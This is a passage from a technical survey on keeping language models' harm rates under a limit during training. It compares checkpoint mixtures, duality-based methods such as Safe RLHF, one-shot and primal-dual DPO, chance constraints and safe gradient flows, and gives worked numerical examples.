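If the problem were convex, the developer could average the weights of all the checkpoints into one model that did at least as well as the mixture. Neural network training is not convex, so this is not guaranteed. In the earlier toy case, with loss cos x and constraint sin x ≤ 0.5, an equal mixture of x = 0 and x = π/2 meets the limit exactly. Averaging the two gives x = π/4, where sin x is about 0.71, which exceeds the limit.

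### Checkpoints that take turns breaking a limit

Chen and colleagues compared mixtures with single checkpoints in an experiment on predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They trained their 201-unit network on 70% of 6,172 records and tested it on the rest. The constraint was equal recall for Black and white defendants, where recall is the share of people who did reoffend whom the network had predicted would. They saved the weights once per pass through the data, after discarding the first 1,000 steps. These are the test results:

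| System | Accuracy | Recall, Black defendants | Recall, white defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65.6% | 50.0% | 28.9% | 21 points |
| Full mixture | 63.4% | 46.3% | 41.0% | 5 points |
| Mixture reduced to two checkpoints | 66.0% | 48.8% | 41.4% | 7 points |
| Last checkpoint | 67.2% | 66.1% | 36.8% | 29 points |
| Checkpoint with the lowest loss | 66.7% | 55.3% | 40.2% | 15 points |

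The last checkpoint had a larger gap than the network trained with no constraint at all. This is good evidence that the last checkpoint can be a bad choice, but it comes from a single random split with about 1,850 test records, and only the reoffenders among them count towards recall, so the difference between 5 and 7 points could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues also chose their "best" checkpoint by its loss alone. They did not test the obvious alternative, which is to choose one that also meets the constraint, as a developer would.

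The constraint consisted of two inequalities, one for each direction of the gap between the two recalls. During training, the recalls oscillated and the network violated the inequalities alternately. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the game has no pure equilibrium. A mixture helps because it can combine a network that favours one group with an equally accurate network that favours the other.

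Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, measured how often a model violates its constraints during training. They trained a two-layer network to predict reoffending, with constraints on how much a prediction could change when only the defendant's recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy settled, about halfway through training, each constraint but one was violated on 30% to 45% of iterations. Because the violations happened at different times, at least one constraint was violated on 85% of iterations. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point during that period would probably have a model that violated a constraint.

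The checkpoint might not have broken the limit by much, though. In the same experiment, the last checkpoint and a random mixture had similar accuracy and similar violations. The largest violation also fell by up to a factor of ten as Elenter and colleagues gave the model more capacity. They prove a bound that helps explain this, which the next section covers with the duality theory. Their constraints were smooth functions of the predicted probabilities, while Chen and colleagues constrained counts of yes-or-no decisions, which may be why the last checkpoint did so much worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A harm rate is also a count, but sampling makes it change smoothly with a language model's weights, so neither experiment closely matches the harm-rate case.

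With one harm limit, a mixture that meets the limit always contains a checkpoint that meets it, because the checkpoints' harm rates can't all be above their average. With two limits, there may be no checkpoint that meets both. Suppose one checkpoint gives dangerous instructions 0% of the time and harassing replies 2% of the time, and another does the reverse. An equal mixture meets a 1% limit on both harms, but each checkpoint exceeds the limit on one of them.

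A developer with one harm limit can deploy a single checkpoint, but gives up the guarantee on task loss. In the toy case, the only safe choice that training visits may be x = 0, which has a loss of 1, compared with 0.87 for the best safe single choice and 0.5 for the mixture.

The developer also has to find the right checkpoint by measurement, and a checkpoint can look safer than it is by chance. If 100 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 2% and the developer tests each on 500 replies, six or seven will probably show a rate of 1% or less. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh replies would usually expose the mistake.

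### Shrinking a mixture

A developer who wants to keep the mixture's guarantees doesn't need all T checkpoints. Cotter and colleagues showed how to cut a mixture down to at most one model more than the number of constraints. The developer measures the task loss and harm rate of every saved checkpoint, then chooses the probabilities pₜ by solving a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the conditions are linear:

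minimise Σ pₜ·f(θₜ) subject to Σ pₜ·H(θₜ) ≤ α + ε, Σ pₜ = 1 and every pₜ ≥ 0

If ε is the excess the theorem allows, the original mixture satisfies these conditions, so the best solution is at least as good as that mixture.

Counting the conditions that hold with equality proves that few checkpoints remain. A linear programme of this kind has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region, and with T unknowns, at least T conditions hold with equality at a corner. One is the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and the harm limit may be another. At least T − 2 others must have the form pₜ = 0, so at most two checkpoints have nonzero probability. With J limits, the same count gives at most J + 1.

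Here is an invented example with a 1% limit and ε = 0:

| Checkpoint | Harm rate | Task loss | Equal mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.60 | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0.6% | 0.40 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 1.4% | 0.35 | 25% | 50% |
| D | 2.0% | 0.45 | 25% | 0% |

Both mixtures have a harm rate of exactly 1%, but the task loss is 0.45 for the equal mixture and 0.375 for the best one. Checkpoint B alone would meet the limit with a loss of 0.40. The second model therefore improves the task loss by only 0.025, and the developer can decide whether that is worth the trouble. (When two models with different harm rates remain and the mixture sits exactly at the limit, one of them is always above it.)

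In practice, Cotter and colleagues search for the smallest ε at which the programme has a solution, rather than using the theorem's ε. If there are too many checkpoints, they take a sample first. On their census task, this cut 100 models to three, and test error fell slightly, from 14.4% to 14.2%. On a handwritten-digit recognition task with four kinds of corruption, it cut 100 models to one and reduced the average test error from about 2.0% to 1.6%.

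Shrinking the mixture can also overfit the training data. The three census models met every limit in training but narrowly missed two limits on test data. When Chen and colleagues shrank their mixture to two networks, the recall gap fell from 2.1 to 0.2 points in training but rose from 5 to 7 points on the test set. The programme selects checkpoints using measured rates, so it will tend to pick those whose measured rates are, by chance, better than their true rates.

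### Serving several models

Deploying a mixture of large language models mainly requires more memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so two take up 32 and a mixture of 100 takes up 1,600. A second copy of a model with 405 billion weights adds 810 gigabytes. The computation per reply hardly changes, because only one model answers each request.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of this memory use because all the checkpoints share the same frozen base model. An adapter with 40 million weights takes 80 megabytes. Measurement may then be a bigger burden than memory. Testing 500 replies from each of 100 candidates requires 50,000 judgements, and the developer still has to test every model that stays in the mixture.

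A more principled objection is that random treatment is unfair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it violates the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. In their experiment, two defendants with identical records could receive different predictions because the system drew different networks. They say clustering or combining models can reduce the randomness, but warn that this may require too much computation for large networks. Elenter and colleagues add that randomisation makes decisions harder to explain.

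The fairness objection is much weaker for a chatbot. Chatbots usually sample their replies, so two people who ask the same question already get different answers. The objection is stronger if the developer assigns a checkpoint to each user, or if the model makes decisions about people, such as screening job applications. In all these cases, the developer can investigate a harmful reply only if it has recorded which checkpoint produced that reply. The developer may also have to explain why it knowingly included a model that breaks the limit in the system.

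Cotter and colleagues suggest turning a small mixture into a deterministic classifier by averaging or voting, but they call this a heuristic. Voting also has no obvious meaning for long pieces of text. A developer could instead train one language model on replies sampled from the mixture. This model would have the same harm rate if it copied the mixture perfectly, but even small copying errors could push it over a 1% limit.

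### Making the last checkpoint converge

Unlike a deterministic classifier, a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and a mixture of two such distributions is also a distribution over replies. If a single model could represent every such distribution, it could do anything a mixture of models can. The training procedure would then only have to converge.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, propose a procedure whose last iterate is proved to converge. Their method maximises an average helpfulness score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while keeping an average safety score above a threshold. This threshold limits the harm rate only if the safety score records just whether a reply is harmful.

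Ordinary updates can fail even in a very simple game. Let one player choose x to raise the product xy, and the other choose y to lower it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the simultaneous updates are:

x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x

Each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so they spiral outwards. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

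An optimistic update also uses a prediction of the next gradient. One simple version replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes the gradient will change by the same amount again. If both players do this in the example, they spiral inwards instead, and after 1,000 steps their distance is about 1/160 of the original.

Li and colleagues prove their strongest result for free distributions, where each update can choose any distribution over replies and solves its optimization problem exactly. The last distribution then converges to the best feasible one. Its KL divergence from that optimum, plus the squared error in the multipliers, is bounded by a quantity that is multiplied by a constant ρ < 1 at every step. The proof assumes bounded scores, some distribution that meets every limit with a margin, and a starting model that gives every possible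 reply probability at least p_min > 0.

For parametrised models, where training can change only the weights, the proven guarantee is convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The bound gains an error term of up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error from a single step, or 200 times that error if ρ = 0.99. The neighbourhood would have to be tiny to enforce a harm limit. By Pinsker's inequality, guaranteeing a harm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum's requires a KL divergence of at most 0.000002.

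The single-step error depends on p_min and on how accurately training carries out each update. Li and colleagues say that large enough batches can make this inaccuracy arbitrarily small. That is plausible for sampling noise, but their gradient steps match the exact updates only if the model has a separate parameter for every reply to every prompt. A neural network shares its weights across all prompts, and larger batches don't change that. The p_min condition is also a problem for long replies. If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of one in a million, the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

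The first experiment was a toy problem with one prompt and two replies, in which the more helpful reply could appear at most 30% of the time. Its frequency converged to 30% under the optimistic updates but kept oscillating under ordinary ones. The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts, using the helpfulness and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The optimistic version met the safety constraint in training, and on about 3,000 test prompts it scored higher than the ordinary version on both helpfulness and safety.

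This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes (0.5 for the multiplier) that make the ordinary method unstable, so the comparison doesn't show how much the optimistic method helps a well-tuned run. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiment, because they updated the weights with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and used the optimistic gradient only for the multiplier.

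### A fixed penalty in place of the game

The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues adds c·max(0, H(θ) − α) to the task loss and avoids mixtures by keeping c fixed. In the two-player game, if the multiplier player always chose its best reply, it would set λ to the cap R whenever the harm rate was above the limit and to zero whenever it was below. The weight player would then face exactly this penalty, with c = R.

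In the toy case with c = 2, cos x + 2·max(0, sin x − 0.5) is lowest at x = π/6 (30 degrees). This is the best single feasible choice, and no multiplier in the ordinary Lagrangian could select it. But gradient steps reach it only if they start below about 63 degrees. From a higher start they end at 90 degrees, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. A larger c narrows the range of starting points that lead there but doesn't eliminate it.

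The theorem of Pandit and colleagues requires the weight c to be at least R_max/ε, the largest reward divided by the acceptable excess. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an excess of 0.001, c must be at least 1,000. If rewards can be negative, breaking the limit can raise the reward by as much as 2R_max, so the weight has to be twice as large as the theorem states.

The theorem also assumes that training finds an exact optimum. This is a stronger assumption than Cotter and colleagues' near-perfect optimiser, but training has to find the optimum only once. The theorem limits only the average harm, so individual replies can still be harmful.

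Noisy measurements are also a problem because the penalty switches on and off at the limit. With batches of 64 replies, a model exactly at a 1% limit would trigger the penalty about 47% of the time. Similarly, Cotter and colleagues rejected such penalties because checking whether the penalty applies can take a pass over the entire dataset.

Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' system to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held for ordinary prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Pandit and colleagues also report a gain of 70 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which is the same result, because a 70-point gain corresponds to a 60% win rate.

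Their system also used a new cost model, trained on replies labelled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons between replies. Its classifications matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. The better cost model could account for much of the preference, so the win rate is weak evidence for the penalty itself. The win rate also doesn't measure whether the system kept to its limit. A developer can't use the cost model to verify a 1% limit either, because its classifications differ from human judgements on about 8% of replies.

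## Does duality over output distributions give a better guarantee?

The harm rate is linear in a language model's output distribution, though it is not convex in the model's weights. A second line of theory therefore solves the constrained problem over all possible output distributions, then bounds how far a real model falls short of that solution. The resulting guarantees cover a single model instead of a checkpoint mixture, and they don't require the kernel regime. However, they assume that the model can represent almost any output distribution and that training finds the best possible weights.

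### The problem becomes convex

Let π be any rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over replies, whether or not a network can produce it. Mixing two such rules equally gives a rule whose harm rate H(π) is halfway between theirs, so H is linear in π.

Methods of this kind usually measure performance with a learned reward r(x, y), which scores how helpful a reply is, and penalise moving away from the starting model π₀. The task loss is then:

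f(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(x, y)]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The average reward is linear in π and the KL divergence is convex, so minimising f(π) subject to H(π) ≤ α is a convex problem. If some distribution is strictly below the limit, strong duality holds, so minimising the Lagrangian at the best multiplier λ\* gives the best feasible distribution. In the earlier cosine example, minimising the Lagrangian could not identify the best feasible choice at any multiplier.

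The solution also has a formula. For a fixed λ, define:

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λh(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this formula and substituting it into the Lagrangian gives, for every π:

L(π, λ) = Q(λ) + β·KL(π ‖ π_λ), where Q(λ) = −β·E[ln Z(x)] − λα

The KL term has its minimum of zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ uniquely minimises the Lagrangian, and the dual function Q(λ) is that minimum value. Q is concave with slope H(π_λ) − α, so it peaks where the harm rate equals the limit, or at λ = 0 if the limit is not binding.

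Suppose the starting model gives harmful replies 5% of the time on every prompt, harmful replies earn 0.2 more reward than harmless ones, and β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of harm by exp((0.2 − λ)/0.1). With the multiplier λ set to zero, the odds rise 7.4-fold and the harm rate goes from 5% to 28%. Lowering it to 1% requires λ = 0.365.

### From Safe RLHF to one-shot training

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, is the historical baseline for this work. People compare pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The developer trains a reward model on the first set of comparisons and a cost model on the second, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward minus λ times the cost, updating λ during training. Because the objective keeps changing, the language model may oscillate instead of settling. Li and colleagues addressed this problem with optimistic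 updates.

The formula for Q offers a shortcut, because Q depends only on the starting model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multiplier before training the language model at all. Their method has two stages:

1. Sample replies from the starting model, score them, and find the λ that maximises Q. This is a concave problem with one variable per limit.
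2. Keep λ fixed and train the language model once on the combined score, reward minus λ times cost.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies labelled better and worse. The labels are artificial, assigned so that a reply with a higher combined score is more likely to be labelled better.

The first stage scored 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and a developer can reuse those scores for any limit. Huang and colleagues tried eight safety requirements on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and report that the predicted safety improvements matched the measured ones well. They also prove that errors in the cost model cause roughly proportional errors in meeting the limit, provided that the true optimum still satisfies the limit under the flawed model.

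Estimates of Z(x) from samples can be far off, though. At β = 0.1, a reply that scores 1 point higher than the rest gets about 22,000 times the weight. Such a reply could make up most of Z(x) even if the starting model produces it only once in 10,000 tries, and 128 samples would almost always miss it.

The second stage reaches the optimum only if the language model can represent every output distribution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. No real model can, so we need to know how far from the optimum this limitation leaves the result.

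### What the parametrisation gap does to the limit

The parametrisation gap ν measures that shortfall as the largest distance between any desired output distribution and the nearest one the model can represent. The idea comes from work on classifiers and other predictors, where the distance is between the predictors' outputs.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, combined ν with sampling error. They compare the best feasible task loss with the dual value, which is the highest point of the dual function when a developer computes it from samples. With high probability, the two differ by at most:

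(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

M bounds how fast the losses change with the model's output, Δ bounds the multipliers, and ζ is the sampling error. The theorem also bounds the violation of each limit by ζ alone, with no ν term.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it holds for at least one of the models that minimise the Lagrangian but not necessarily all of them, and training may return one for which it fails. In the cosine example, both x = 0 and x = π/2 minimise the Lagrangian at λ = 1, but only x = 0 is feasible.

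The sampling error is also large, because ζ has to hold for every model that training might produce. One of their formulas for it uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension were 40 million, about one per weight of a small adapter, reducing ζ to 0.01 would take roughly 12 trillion labelled examples. Testing one finished model to the same accuracy, with 99% confidence, takes about 23,000.

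Elenter and colleagues proved that, at the best multiplier, every minimiser's constraint values are within order √ν of the ideal solution's. This helps explain why their last checkpoint did about as well as a mixture, and why violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as they made the model richer. They varied richness by using a fixed random map to reduce the input data to fewer dimensions. If violations scale with √ν, a tenfold drop means ν fell a hundredfold.

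Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, extended this to language models. In their version, for every distribution π there must be weights θ that satisfy two conditions on every prompt:

- The probabilities that the model and π give to the possible replies differ by at most ν in total.
- The model's KL divergence from π₀ differs from that of π by at most ν.

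For a harm limit and a fixed λ, the square root has a short derivation. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Replacing π_λ with the nearest model can lower the average reward by ν, raise the harm term by λν and raise the KL term by βν. The best weights do at least as well as that model, so their Lagrangian is at most (1 + β + λ)ν above the minimum. By the identity for L(π, λ), this excess equals β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ), where π_θ is the model with the best weights. Pinsker's inequality then gives:

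|H(π_θ) − H(π_λ)| ≤ √((1 + β + λ)ν / (2β))

This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' bound for the one-shot method when their curvature constant takes its largest possible value for a harm indicator. The square root appears because the Lagrangian is flat near its minimum, so a model can very nearly minimize it and still have a noticeably different harm rate from the minimizer's.

Zhang and colleagues also propose an iterative method, which keeps updating λ as the model trains. Its multiplier can be slightly wrong as well, so its bound is looser:

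constraint error ≤ 2√(κ(M + β + Mλ)ν)

M is now the largest size of any score, and κ is a conditioning constant that depends on the curvature of Q.

### How small must ν be?

With M = 1, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and κ = 1, keeping the error to 0.01 requires a ν of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. That error is one percentage point, so a model with a 1% limit could have a harm rate of 2%.

Setting κ = 1 is also generous. The curvature of Q is the variance of the harm label divided by β. In the example with the 5% starting rate, the curvature falls from 2.0 at λ = 0 to 0.1 at the best multiplier, which makes κ about 43.

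| Bound | ν for an error of 1 point | ν for an error of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, κ = 1 and λ = 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Iterative, 5% example | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One-shot, 5% example | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Zhang and colleagues report no measured value of ν, and Elenter and colleagues say its exact value is generally not straightforward to determine. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to think ν is small. The first is that large transformers are universal approximators, meaning that a big enough one can come as close as you like to any function in a broad class. The second is that developers deliberately keep aligned models close to the starting model.

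The first reason doesn't help with a particular model, because universal approximation doesn't establish how close a 7-billion-weight transformer gets. Taken literally, the assumption is false for such a model. Consider rules that always give the same reply to a given prompt, choosing one of two replies for each prompt. If ν is below 1, then for every rule, some setting of the weights gives each chosen reply a probability above one half. A setting can do this for only one rule, so the model needs at least as many settings as there are rules. With 16 bits per weight, it has at most 2^(112 billion) settings. But N prompts allow 2^N rules, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 33 trillion prompts of just three tokens. Some rules therefore have no matching setting, so ν is at least 1 and the bounds are useless.

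This problem looks fixable because Zhang and colleagues' proofs never use such arbitrary rules. They apply the assumption only to distributions of the form π_λ and require closeness only on average over prompts. The second reason is relevant here because π_λ is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted, and the reweighting is mild if the scores are small compared with β.

Even so, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is a very small distance for whole replies. Errors can add up across tokens, so guaranteeing this distance for a 100-token reply means keeping the error on each token to about 10⁻⁷. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which can represent fewer distributions than the full set of weights.

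### Training still has to find the best weights

If ν is small, good weights exist, but training also has to find them. Zhang and colleagues' theorems assume that each round of training finds the exact minimiser of the Lagrangian. An appendix allows each round to fall short by a fixed amount, but only in the search for λ. The final bound still applies to the best possible weights for the λ found.

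The one-shot derivation shows how accurate training would have to be. If the trained model's Lagrangian is ρ above that of the best weights, ρ simply joins the other error:

β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ) ≤ (1 + β + λ)ν + ρ

To guarantee a harm-rate error of at most one percentage point at β = 0.1, the right-hand side must be at most 0.00002. Even with ν = 0, training would have to bring the Lagrangian within 0.00002 of its minimum, with rewards between 0 and 1.

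The earlier one-weight model, with harm probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ³)), shows that gradient training can fail even when a model is rich. Its ν is essentially zero, but gradient training that starts at θ = 0 never changes θ, so the harm rate stays at 50% whatever the multiplier.

The width assumption of Chen and colleagues removes the need for a perfect optimiser, but only for networks that stay almost linear in their weights, and language models often don't. Richness requires no linearity, so it is a more believable description of a large language model. It also suits text generation better because the harm rate is linear in the output distribution. But it leaves the non-convex training problem unsolved, and it is harder to check, since a developer can count a network's units but can't determine ν from its architecture.

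### Iterative and one-shot training compared

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The theorems allow any bounded score, including a harm indicator, but the experiments limit the mean cost-model score, as do Safe RLHF and the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Very safe replies can offset harmful ones in a mean, so a limit on the mean score is not a limit on the harm rate.

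The average safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, had to rise by at least 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 points. Both methods trained for four passes through the data. The one-shot method used a fixed multiplier, and the iterative method started from that multiplier and updated it. For each update, the iterative method sampled 64 replies to each of 600 prompts, or 38,400 replies. This sampling added about two and a half hours in total. The table shows the improvements on test prompts.

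| Required safety gain | One-shot safety | Iterative safety | One-shot helpfulness | Iterative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The iterative method met six of the seven requirements and the one-shot method met two. The iterative models were also more helpful every time. On average, the iterative method missed its target by 0.7 points in either direction, compared with 1.5 for the one-shot method. (The paper gives identical iterative results for thresholds 3 and 4, so they may come from the same model.)

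These results give less assurance to a developer who has to promise that a limit holds. The 95% confidence interval for the iterative method's safety gain lies entirely above the requirement only when the requirement is 5, 8 or 9. The cost model that guided training also scored the replies, so this test can't reveal the cost model's mistakes. But GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the iterative method's replies better on both helpfulness and safety at most thresholds, and safer at every threshold on 100 deliberately harmful prompts.

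The theory would suggest the opposite ranking, since the iterative method has the looser bound. The iterative method probably ranks higher because it adjusts λ based on measurements of the trained model. The one-shot multiplier is right for the ideal distribution π_λ, but the one-shot method does not correct it if the trained model differs from π_λ, whether because of ν, too little training or a poor estimate of Q.

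In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness while requiring minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour, in 14 combinations. By their figures, the models met 19 of the 28 individual requirements, but met both in only seven of the 14 runs. They nonetheless describe both constraints as generally satisfied. Most shortfalls were small, and the largest was 0.26, in a run that required a humour gain of 1.2. Stricter requirements also made the models less helpful. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when both required gains were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.

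### Primal-dual DPO

Zhang and colleagues take the reward and cost models as given in their bounds, although errors in those models may matter as much as ν. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025, revised February 2026) bounds the effect of learning from a limited number of human comparisons. Its method trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, because it needs no separate cost model.

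The trick is to run the formula for π_λ backwards. First train a model π_r for helpfulness alone, using ordinary DPO. If π is the best model for a given λ, then the cost c(x, y) of a reply must satisfy:

c(x, y) = (β/λ) · ln(π_r(y | x) / π(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

A reply's cost can be inferred from how much less often the constrained model gives it than the helpfulness-only model does. The developer can therefore train π directly, so that these implied costs predict which reply in each pair people judged more harmful. In an expanded version of the work, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that for a fixed λ this direct training has the same optimal solutions as training reward and cost models and then minimising the Lagrangian.

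The full method alternates between training π and updating λ, and its guarantee covers an equal mixture of the K models it produces. One term in the excess average cost shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it requires training four times as many models. Other terms measure errors in the preference data and the cost estimates.

Those other terms make the bound unusable for real text. They grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt–reply pairs, because the analysis treats every pair as separate, so data on one reply gives no information about another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies, and a useful bound would require more labelled examples than that. The analysis also has no parametrisation gap, because π can be practically any distribution.

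Du and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety and helpfulness comparisons, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The expanded version covers three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Most variants use a fixed penalty, with λ set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive variant starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ using 1,024 safety-labeled replies. Wei and colleagues found that it improved on the fixed versions with less than an hour of extra training.

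## Can the share of bad outputs be limited directly, rather than an average score?

The language-model experiments on duality limited the mean of a cost model's scores, but a developer with a harm limit cares about how many replies are bad. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They count any reply with a cost above zero as unsafe and consider a model that gives two replies, with costs of −10 and 5. The mean cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but half the replies are unsafe.

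This also happens with trained models. Safe RLHF lowered the mean cost of Llama 3.2 3B's replies to −6.92, far below the limit of zero, but 23% of replies still had a cost above zero. The harm rate H doesn't have this problem, because it averages labels that are 0 or 1.

### How loosely a mean controls a share

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the gap remains even if costs can't go below zero. Suppose a developer limits the mean cost to 0.05 and counts a reply as bad if it costs more than 0.1. If 30% of replies cost 0.15 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is 0.045, which is within the limit even though 30% of the replies are bad. By their proposition, the bad share could be anything below 0.05/0.1, or 50%. Markov's inequality rules out a larger share, so limiting the mean does limit the bad share, but keeping that share to 5% this way requires a mean limit of 0.005.

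Peng and colleagues' remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe replies count as zero. On Alpaca-7B, their method and Safe RLHF reached similar mean costs (−13.85 and −12.50), but 3.9% of replies had costs above zero with their method, compared with 9.4% with Safe RLHF. GPT-4, judging replies to a different set of prompts, rated far fewer of them safe, 72% for their model and 51% for Safe RLHF.

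The mean of max(C, 0) is never negative, and it is zero only if every reply is safe. The usual duality results require that some model be below the limit by a margin, which is impossible when the limit is zero. The penalty weight is therefore not a true Lagrange multiplier. It never decreases, and it stops rising when it reaches a cap.

### A limit on the share of regressions

Entesari and Fazlyab limit a share explicitly, using a chance constraint, which is a limit on how often something may happen. They start from an aligned model with weights θ₀ and a set of harmful or sensitive prompts xᵢ, each with a stored safe reply yᵢ. For each pair they measure how much fine-tuning has lowered the log-likelihood of the safe reply:

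Δᵢ = ln π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀) − ln π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The constraint allows at most a share α of the pairs to have Δᵢ above a threshold τ. With τ = 0.1, a pair counts as a regression if the model has become about 10% less likely to give the stored reply. This is strict for long replies, since it allows a loss of only about 0.1% per token in a 100-token reply. Here α limits the share of regressions, not the share of harmful replies.

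As a surrogate for the count of regressions, they use a ramp:

ramp(z) = max(1 + βz, 0), where z = Δᵢ − τ

The ramp is at least 1 whenever z is positive, so keeping its average within α keeps the share of regressions within α too. Here is an example with 100 pairs and the settings from their main experiments, β = 10, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05:

| Number of pairs | Δ | z | Ramp per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
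| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 95 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5, so the average is 0.05 and the constraint is tight, even though only 1% of the pairs have regressed. The pair at 0.3 counts as three regressions, and four pairs below the threshold together count as the other two.

At these settings the ramp simplifies to 10·max(Δ, 0), so the constraint requires the mean of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005, the same limit that Markov's inequality gave above. The method as run therefore still limits a mean, but gains on easy examples can't offset losses on hard ones.

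With other settings, even the starting model can violate the limit. If β is 1 instead of 10, an unchanged pair scores 0.9, so the average starts at 18 times the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab also propose an exponential surrogate, exp(βz), which connects the constraint to a standard measure of risk in finance. With this surrogate, an unchanged pair scores 0.37 at β = 10 and τ = 0.1, so β would have to be about 30 or more for the starting model to meet the limit.

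A chance constraint applies to one cost threshold, while *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains all thresholds at once. It uses first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the share of replies above any given cost should be no larger than for a reference model. A developer can weight the quantiles to put more emphasis on the worst replies.

### Correcting the direction of each step

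Let g(θ) be the average ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇f. Entesari and Fazlyab instead look for the nearest direction d that satisfies:

∇g · d ≤ −κg

The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes when the weights move along d. When g is zero, it must not rise. When g is negative, it can rise, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. The constant κ sets how much of the remaining slack one move can use.

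If −∇f already satisfies the condition, the update is ordinary fine-tuning. Otherwise, the allowed directions form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to ∇g, and the nearest allowed direction lies straight across that boundary:

d = −∇f − λ∇g

Substituting this into ∇g · d = −κg and solving for λ gives:

λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

Suppose a model has two weights, with −∇f = (2, 1), ∇g = (1, 0), g = −0.01 and κ = 50. The condition then limits the first component of d to at most 0.5. The formula gives λ = 1.5 and d = (0.5, 1), which slows the movement towards the limit and leaves the rest of the step unchanged. This λ acts as a multiplier, but the method computes it afresh at every step, so it doesn't have to build up through violations as the multiplier in the two-player game does.

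### What is proved and what is run

The proof is short. If the weights move continuously along d, g changes at a rate of at most −κg, and so:

g(t) ≤ g(0)·e^(−κt)

If g starts below zero, it stays at or below zero throughout training. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022) developed the general theory of this "safe gradient flow" in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*. They emphasise that the weights satisfy the constraint whenever training stops.

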